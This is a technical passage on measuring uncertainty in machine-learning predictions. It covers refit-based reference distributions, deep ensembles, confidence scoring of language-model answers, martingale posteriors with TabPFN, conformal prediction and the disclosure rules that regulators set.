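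### Two hundred networks as a yardstick

Jiménez and colleagues instead compare each method with the variation it is meant to estimate. They call this the reference distribution and obtain it by training networks on many independent data sets, using several random seeds for each.

Their main test uses an artificial curve with one input:

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = x^4 .$$

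Where $x$ is below 0.4, the curve oscillates quickly and the data have almost no noise. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth but the data are noisy. The experiment drew 20 data sets and trained ten networks on each, 200 in total, and repeated this with 50, 100 and 500 examples per data set. Each network had four hidden layers of 100 neurons. The variance of the 200 predictions at an input splits into a part from data variability and a part from training randomness, as in the nested design described earlier.

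For a real problem, they predicted the logarithm of a trip's duration from New York taxi records. They could not draw new data sets, so they divided 1.2 million trips into 100 subsets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each. Subsets with no trips in common imitate new samples better than bootstrap samples do, but the approach requires far more data than most applications have.

The table gives each method's average epistemic variance. The taxi reference value comes from adding the differences in the paper to the methods' estimates.

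| Method | Curve, 100 examples | Curve, 500 examples | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.0055 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0636 |
| Deep evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 | – |
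| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |

Jiménez and colleagues conclude in the text that every method's estimates fall systematically below the reference. The averages for deep ensembles, bootstrap ensembles and dropout are below it in all three columns, but those for the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are above it each time, by a factor of about 100 in one case. A few extreme inputs could raise an average while most estimates stay low. Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge that these two Bayesian methods give higher estimates when data is scarce, and attribute this to a failure to learn the curve.

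The settings may explain much of it. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs were short and used small steps, and their noise estimates were also far too high. These figures are therefore weak evidence of what an exact posterior would give.

Deep evidential regression trains a single network to output its own uncertainty. Its estimate rose from 0.003 to 0.013 as the data increased, when it should have fallen. It matches the reference at 500 examples only because of this rise, so a match at one sample size is weak evidence that a method works.

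The researchers think the deep ensemble fell short because it leaves out data variability. When they removed data variability from the reference too, the ensemble's estimates came much closer to the reference on the curve and matched it on the taxi trips.

Leaving out data variability cannot easily explain the whole sixfold gap on the curve with 100 examples, because the paper also reports that training randomness contributed more than data variability at almost every input. The bootstrap ensemble, which does vary the data, fell just as short. Training length is another possible cause, since networks that train for less time may differ less from one another. The paper lists 500 passes through the data for the reference networks, and 50, 250 and 500 for the ensembles.

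### Bias that looks like noise

The reference distribution also misses any error that all 200 networks share, because a shared error doesn't make them disagree. Jiménez and colleagues call the systematic part of the error "bias" and argue that it is part of epistemic uncertainty, since better knowledge would remove it.

Regularisation can bias a network's fit away from the curve even when the network is able to represent it. The term covers penalties on large weights, early stopping and similar measures that keep a network from fitting noise. These measures also make refits agree more closely. The tight prior on the five-point slope similarly produced a narrow interval far from the best-fitting value.

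The error does not vanish from the output, however, because many networks also estimate the noise. Such a network predicts a mean $m$ and a variance $s^2$ at each input and minimises

$$\frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log s^2 .$$

If the true mean is $f$ and the true noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the average squared difference between $y$ and the predicted mean $m$ is $\sigma^2 + (f-m)^2$. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance $s^2$ equals this sum. If the predicted mean is off by 0.5 and the true noise variance is 0.01, training therefore leads the network to output a noise variance of 0.26.

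This happened on the left side of the artificial curve. The ensemble smoothed over the rapid oscillations, estimated substantial noise where there was almost none, and gave low epistemic uncertainty. A user would conclude that more data could not help, when in fact the networks had not learned the curve. Increasing the data from 100 to 500 examples lowered the ensemble's epistemic variance from 0.007 to 0.004, but the average bias fell only from 0.147 to 0.100. Across the methods, bias often exceeded the epistemic estimate and was largely unrelated to it.

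This undermines the practice of splitting a prediction's uncertainty by source. The formula for total variance is correct for whatever distribution of predictions a method supplies, but its terms measure noise and lack of knowledge only if the predictions are roughly unbiased. Jiménez and colleagues also cite a benchmark by Mucsányi and co-authors (2024) in which the two estimates were highly correlated, which makes them little help in deciding whether to collect more data.

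For high-stakes uses, they advise checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge, using several methods that capture different sources of variation, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. They also want developers of new methods to state which sources their methods capture and to test them against a reference distribution.

Treating a deep ensemble's uncertainty estimate as a lower bound is sensible because the estimate leaves out both data variability and errors that the ensemble's members share. This is less safe for the Laplace approximation or mean-field variational inference, which can overestimate the variance on familiar inputs. A user could then wrongly conclude that the true variance is even higher than the estimate.

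### How much a deep ensemble misses

Jain and Bates interpret similar evidence more favourably and conclude that deep ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty. Their measurements are largely consistent with the taxi results. In the taxi data, data variability accounts for 0.0033 of the reference variance and training randomness for 0.0096, a ratio of 0.34. Jain and Bates found ratios from 0.11 to 0.66. The taxi ensemble captured 86% of the variance due to training randomness, compared with 84% to 98% for their ensembles.

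The taxi ensemble therefore measured about 64% of the total variance, so its interval was about 80% as wide as it should be. Its estimate was below the reference on 70% to 80% of the test trips, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right. The actual shortfall may be somewhat smaller, because with only five seeds per subset, about 0.0019 of the apparent data variability would be leftover training randomness, and the paper does not describe a correction for this.

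The underlying disagreement is about what the estimate should measure. Jain and Bates want to estimate the mutual information under a Bayesian posterior, and their proof assumes that the model is correctly specified. Jiménez and colleagues want the estimate to include everything that separates the prediction from the true relationship. By that standard, an estimate that perfectly captured data variability and training randomness would still be incomplete.

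The theoretical case for ensembles has a gap too. Jain and Bates's proof also assumes that the parameters are identifiable and that each refit finds the best values. Under those assumptions the random seed makes no difference, so all the uncertainty comes from resampling, which deep ensembles leave out. For example, an ensemble of least-squares lines fitted to the five points would show no uncertainty.

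In neural networks, training randomness is large because those assumptions fail, so the proof doesn't show that this randomness can substitute for the posterior. Another argument is that training runs with different seeds reach different minima, which a full posterior would also cover. This is a reason to expect ensembles to be useful, but it doesn't guarantee that each minimum appears as often as the posterior would require.

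Which reading matters more depends on how the uncertainty estimate will be used. Disagreement among an ensemble's members may rank examples well enough to choose which to label next. Setting a safety margin requires an interval of the right width, which also has to include estimates of data variability and bias from another source.

The size of the network complicates any such correction. According to Jiménez and colleagues, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks can collapse as the networks grow, but Odgers and colleagues found that mean-field intervals widened as the network grew, even where there was plenty of data. A correction that works for a small network may therefore be too large or too small for a larger one, or even adjust the uncertainty in the wrong direction.

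### What the error bars leave out

The computer scientist Ben Recht raised a broader objection in *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (October 2026). The economist Charles Manski has called for government forecasters to report their uncertainty. Recht argues that in practice this nearly always means adding error bars, whose probabilities depend on a chain of modelling decisions that nobody can verify. He thinks only a couple of the many sources of uncertainty Manski lists can be quantified.

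Recht says a good engineer would simply double the error bars. For the mean with the wrong noise, doubling raises the coverage from 49% to 81%, still well short of 95%. Choosing the right multiplier would require knowing the size of the mistake.

The ovarian tumour study described earlier supports part of Recht's objection, because an accurate error bar for the parameters would have shown only about a tenth of the variation in a patient's predicted risk. But the study also shows that researchers can measure more than error bars usually include by repeating the analysis under different reasonable choices.

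Recht argues that people who act on a forecast mostly want to know what to do if the explanation behind it is wrong, and how they would recover. They can't learn this from an interval. A doctor using the tumour model may benefit more from knowing which patients would receive a different decision under another reasonable model, and what further examination could settle their cases.

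## Measuring uncertainty when the parameters are hidden

Almost every method described so far requires the training data, the weights or both. Someone who uses a commercial language model through a website has neither, and a doctor who enters a patient's details into an online risk calculator may see only the resulting number. How much these users can learn about parametric uncertainty depends on the access the developer gives them.

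### Five levels of access

| Access | What a user can measure | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | How answers vary when the user repeats or rewords a question, and how often they are correct where the truth is known | What other training runs would have answered |
| Probabilities | The model's exact probability for each answer, without repeated sampling | What other training runs would have answered |
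| Fine-tuning | How answers vary across repeated fine-tuning runs, including errors in the base model only if fine-tuning corrects them | Variation due to pretraining |
| Weights | The effect of shifting the weights, and the curvature of the loss on substitute data | How tightly the real training data determined the weights |
| Weights, training data and recipe | True refits, on resampled data and with new seeds | Errors that all the refits share |

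Only the last level allows true refits, which require the data and the training recipe but not the old weights, since each refit starts afresh. The old weights are useful when refitting would take too much computation. Gibson (2025), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap*, uses influence functions to estimate what a network would predict after training on randomly reweighted data, and uses held-out outcomes to tune how uneven the data weights are. On ten test functions, the 90% intervals contained 86% of outcomes on average. A Bayesian neural network also averaged 86% according to the paper's table, but about 55% according to its text.

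*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists what access uncertainty methods for language models need. All 11 Bayesian methods in its table address uncertainty in the parameters, as do 10 of the 11 ensemble methods, and all of these need access to the model's internals. Another group of methods compares several answers to the same question. The ones that use only the answers address other sources of variation, such as the wording of the question and the random choice of words in the answers.

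### Many answers from one set of weights

A language model usually draws each word or piece of a word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose we ask a yes-or-no question 1,000 times and get "yes" 900 times. The standard error of that rate is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/1000} = 0.0095$, or about one percentage point. But one refit of the model might have said "yes" 60% of the time and another 97%. The 1,000 answers can't show how much the rate varies between refits because they all came from the same weights.

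Asking the same question repeatedly gives a precise value of the noise term in the law of total variance for one setting of the parameters. Here that value is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Estimating the parameter term requires at least two settings, and rewording the question doesn't supply a second one because it changes the input but not the weights.

A user can work out a model's parameters and still not know how uncertain its predictions are. Suppose a website offers predictions from the five-point line. It returns 4.0 for $x = 3$ and 19.3 for $x = 20$, from which anyone can calculate that the slope is 0.9 and the intercept 1.3. But the user can't tell whether the standard error at $x = 20$ is 4.29, as with five points, or 0.43, as with a hundred times as many, because the slope and intercept don't show how much data the line was fitted to.

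### Scores that predict whether an answer is correct

Most output-only methods for language models estimate the chance that an answer is correct. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 of them on four models: two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used 500 questions from each of four data sets and usually drew five answers per question when a method needed several. For the three data sets with open-ended questions, another language model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

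The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one. It is the same as the c-statistic in the clinical studies, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the open-ended questions for some of the methods.

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model states its confidence once | 0.72 | 23 |
| Stated confidence, combined over five answers | 0.81 | 12 |
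| Model spreads probability over several candidate answers, once | 0.77 | 14 |
| The same, combined over five attempts | 0.83 | 9 |
| Semantic entropy (variety of meanings among five answers) | 0.76 | 16 |
| SteerConf (confidence under prompts that encourage or discourage it) | 0.83 | 16 |
| Agreement between the steps of several chains of reasoning | 0.70 | 28 |

No method was best in every case. On multiple-choice questions, two methods designed for a known list of options did best, with AUROCs of about 0.86. Stated confidence could be very inaccurate on hard questions. The smaller Qwen3 model answered 26% of one data set's questions correctly, and the confidence stated in single answers differed from its accuracy by an average of 64 percentage points. Combining five answers reduced the gap to 32 points.

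Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, train a separate model to score answers. They collected 32,419 answers from seven language models to questions from 20 benchmarks, about half of them involving images, and marked each answer as correct or incorrect. They then fine-tuned an open model with eight billion parameters to predict the mark from the question, the answer, and the names of the benchmark and the model that answered. Scoring a new answer takes one pass through this model and no further queries to the model that gave the answer.

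On 1,953 held-out answers, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.61 for stated confidence and 0.65 for stated confidence combined with answer length. It averaged 0.81 on thirteen models whose answers it had never seen, including GPT-6 Astra. When Hayes and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, the correct one scored higher 73% of the time, so the scores did not simply reflect how hard the questions were. Performance varied by subject, from an AUROC of 0.96 on one benchmark to 0.56 on another, and removing the names of the benchmark and model lowered the overall AUROC to 0.81.

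Pinocchio's probabilities were not as good as its rankings. Their calibration error was 11 percentage points, compared with 1 point for rescaled stated confidence. A low error is easier to achieve here than it sounds, because about half the answers were correct and a method that assigned 52% to every answer would also be well calibrated. On four unseen open models, Pinocchio's error was 26 points, but about 100 marked answers from the new model were enough to reduce it to 6.

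These scores can be very useful for deciding whether to check an answer, but an answer's correctness doesn't determine its parametric uncertainty. If every refit gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, a prediction of heads or tails is as likely to be wrong as right, even though the parameters contribute no uncertainty. If the training text repeats a popular misconception, all the refits may repeat it too, so refitting would miss an error that a scorer trained on marked answers could catch. A correct answer can also be unstable, as the disagreements between van der Wal and colleagues' training runs showed.

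Neither study compared its scores with disagreement among refits. Questions that the training data hardly covers plausibly produce both more varied answers and answers that change more between refits, and researchers could test this on small models using van der Wal and colleagues' public runs. For now, an output-only score is at best an untested proxy for parametric uncertainty. Ou and colleagues found lower uncertainty estimates for larger models under every method they evaluated, but this doesn't establish that refits of larger models would agree more.

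Users can also compare models from different developers. Wang and Zhang describe a method called MUSE that treats disagreement among several models as epistemic uncertainty. These models differ not only in their parameters but also in their architecture, data and fine-tuning. Models trained on much of the same web text may still share errors.

### Simulating the data that nobody collected

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2023), in *Martingale Posterior Distributions*, found a way to get a posterior from predictions alone. If we had data on an entire population, we could calculate its average or its regression slope without any uncertainty. The method therefore simulates the missing data:

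1. Take the model's prediction for the next observation, draw an outcome from it at random, and add that outcome to the data.
2. Repeat this until the simulated observations far outnumber the real ones.
3. Calculate the quantity of interest, such as a slope, from the completed data set.
4. Return to the real data and do it all again many times. The spread of the results is the martingale posterior.

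Suppose 9 out of 10 patients recovered, and a simple model predicts the next patient's outcome by copying that of a randomly chosen earlier patient. It first predicts a 90% chance of recovery. After a simulated recovery this becomes 10/11, or 91%, and after a simulated failure 9/11, or 82%. As simulated patients accumulate, each new one changes the share of recoveries less, and the share settles at a different value in each simulation. The standard deviation of these final shares is 0.09.

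If the model starts with 900 recoveries among 1,000 patients, its first prediction is again 90%. Now a simulated patient changes it by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the final shares have a standard deviation of only 0.009. The first prediction is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much data lies behind it. How strongly the prediction responds to new data does show this. (The copying rule is the Bayesian bootstrap in another form.)

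The word "martingale" refers to a condition on the predictions. If $P_i(A)$ is the predicted probability of an outcome $A$ after $i$ observations $z_{1:i}$, the condition is

$$\mathrm{E}\big[P_{i+1}(A)\mid z_{1:i}\big] = P_i(A).$$

Simulated data contains no new information, so it should not change the predictions on average. The copying rule meets this condition, because $0.9\times\tfrac{10}{11}+0.1\times\tfrac{9}{11}=0.9$. The condition guarantees that the predictions converge. If they come from an ordinary Bayesian model, the martingale posterior equals that model's usual posterior.

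### Pretrained models for tables

TabPFN, a natural candidate for this method, is a transformer trained on a huge variety of synthetic tables to approximate Bayesian predictions. It can therefore read a new table of examples and predict the outcome for another row without further training. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the model's uncertainty depends closely on the prior built into its synthetic data. The prediction for a row also mixes noise with lack of knowledge, and simulation is one way to separate the two.

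Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *TabMGP*, use TabPFN for every step of the simulation. They draw each new input from the existing rows and its outcome from TabPFN's prediction, usually adding 500 rows. Then they fit an ordinary linear or logistic regression to the completed table. They tested the method on 30 problems, drawing 100 data sets for each and counting how often a 95% credible region contained the coefficients that unlimited data would give. For real data, they used the full data set in place of unlimited data.

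| Problems | Simulation with TabPFN | Bayesian bootstrap | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 linear, simulated data | 99–100% | 46–66% | 98–100% |
| 9 linear, real data | 90–100% | 66–95% | 98–100% |
| 4 logistic, simulated data | 78–91% | 78–91% | 96–100% |
| 8 logistic, real data | 87–100% | 88–100% | 93–100% |
| 2 with more than two classes, real data | 93–97% | 68–79% | 88–91% |

The normal approximation uses the curvature of the loss, as the Laplace approximation does. Its coverage was usually at least as high as TabPFN's, but its posterior variance was larger in 28 of the 30 problems, so TabPFN's advantage is mostly in precision. TabPFN's coverage was still well below 95% on the simulated logistic problems. On the simulated linear ones it was near 100%, so the regions were wider than necessary. Ng and colleagues also report that TabPFN did better than a standard Bayesian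 posterior, but that comparison is less informative because the standard posterior's prior came from the same data. This counts the data twice and halves the variance in the linear problems.

TabPFN does not strictly satisfy the martingale condition. According to *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025), the spread of such models' predictions shrinks slightly over the first few simulated steps and then stabilises. Ng and colleagues argue that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and recommend checking that the estimates stop drifting as the simulation gets longer. Each simulated table takes one to four minutes to produce, and a posterior requires many.

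Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, use TabPFN only for the initial prediction, then update it after each simulated outcome with a fixed formula that guarantees the martingale condition. The calculation takes seconds. But in the patient example, all the information about the amount of data came from how strongly the prediction responded to a new outcome, and here the formula sets that response from the number of rows and columns. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) therefore objects that the result mixes TabPFN's uncertainty with uncertainty from the formula.

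*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) uses martingale posteriors to estimate the effects of treatments, and *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses them to judge rules for choosing which measurement to take next. However, *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) finds that martingale posterior intervals can be badly calibrated when the predictive model is even mildly wrong, and proposes a correction that needs no extra simulation.

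In all these uses, the uncertainty concerns a quantity in the user's own table, such as a regression slope. TabPFN's weights stay fixed, so the posterior doesn't show how the answer would change if the developers retrained the model.

### Whether language models meet the condition

A language model can also predict the next case from a list of examples in its prompt. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The patients' order is arbitrary, so it should make no difference whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first.

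They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three kinds of simulated data and found violations of the martingale condition in some settings. The condition held over short simulations, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't fall with more examples the way Bayesian learning requires. Ng and colleagues point out two relevant differences from TabPFN: a language model's predictions depend on the order of the examples, and its developers trained it to continue text, not to approximate Bayesian predictions from tables.

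These are old models, and the violations may be less serious than they sound. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) shows that although sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction, a model's total predictive loss can still stay close to that of a Bayesian one. That would be reassuring about its predictions, but small errors can accumulate over a long simulation. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) stabilises a language model's predictions so that a martingale posterior exists. Even then, the posterior would describe uncertainty about the examples in the prompt, with the model's billions of weights held constant.

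### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces intervals with guaranteed coverage and requires only a model's predictions and some cases with known outcomes. Suppose a user of the five-point line records nine new outcomes for inputs between 1 and 5, and the largest of the nine errors is 1.4. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so the prediction plus or minus 1.4 is a 90% interval. At $x = 3$, the interval runs from 2.6 to 5.4.

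With $n$ recorded cases and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the margin is the $k$-th smallest error, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means their order carries no information, but the model need not be correct, because a bad model gets wide intervals. For multiple-choice questions, the method returns a set of options instead of an interval.

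Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds on average. Intervals could contain the outcome for 97% of a group that makes up four fifths of the population, but for only 62% of everyone else, and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also averages over different sets of recorded cases, so the true coverage of one user's intervals can differ from 90%. The standard deviation of that coverage is typically 9 percentage points with nine cases and 1 point with about 1,000. More refined versions let the margin vary between groups of similar inputs.

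At $x = 20$, the basic rule still gives a margin of 1.4 and an interval from 17.9 to 20.7, even though the line is far more uncertain at that point. The recorded cases all had inputs between 1 and 5, so the guarantee doesn't apply there. The guarantee also fails if the developer replaces the model without telling the user, who then has to record new errors.

Xin and colleagues found that rewording a question to a language model could change the resulting set of options. Averaging each option's score over several phrasings and training a small classifier on the model's internal state made the sets up to two to four times smaller than sets based on the raw probabilities. Most of that improvement came from the classifier, and the main version of the method needs access to the model's internals. If the new questions are reworded but the recorded ones are not, the guarantee requires a further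 assumption about how the rewording works.

Conformal prediction therefore measures something different from a bootstrap or a posterior. Its intervals have to cover noise, bias and uncertain parameters together, so a user can't tell from a wide interval whether more training data would help.

### What developers could publish

For some models, users need very little extra information to measure uncertainty. For the five-point line, the developer could publish three numbers (the variances of the intercept and slope, and their covariance), from which users could calculate the standard error at any input. A logistic regression with eight predictors would require 45 such numbers. For more complicated models, a developer could attach an interval from refits to each prediction, publish the instability plots used for clinical models, or release the refits themselves, as Thomassen and colleagues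 suggest.

The developer of a large language model can't easily repeat the pretraining, but could train several smaller versions with different seeds and data, and report how often their answers agree. Repeating only the fine-tuning would take less compute and would still show which answers depend on that stage.

Outsiders can sometimes measure a model's parametric uncertainty themselves. Huang, Shen and colleagues could test Chatbot Arena's rankings because its votes were public and its method was a known form of logistic regression. For a fitted line, summary statistics are enough, because the number of points, the average and spread of the inputs, and the residual variance determine the standard error of any prediction.

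An outsider who has the data but not the modelling procedure can still refit a model, but the spread of the results will reflect the outsider's procedure rather than the original one. The ovarian tumour study found that choices about the procedure could matter far more than the training sample.

Current rules mainly cover average performance. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should justify their sample size, report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describe the model in enough detail for others to use and evaluate it. A confidence interval for performance can be narrow even when the predictions for individual patients are unstable, as happened with the heart attack models.

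Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. The instructions for each system must state its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and requires providers to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Neither article mentions refits or requires an interval around an individual prediction.

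These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law covers.
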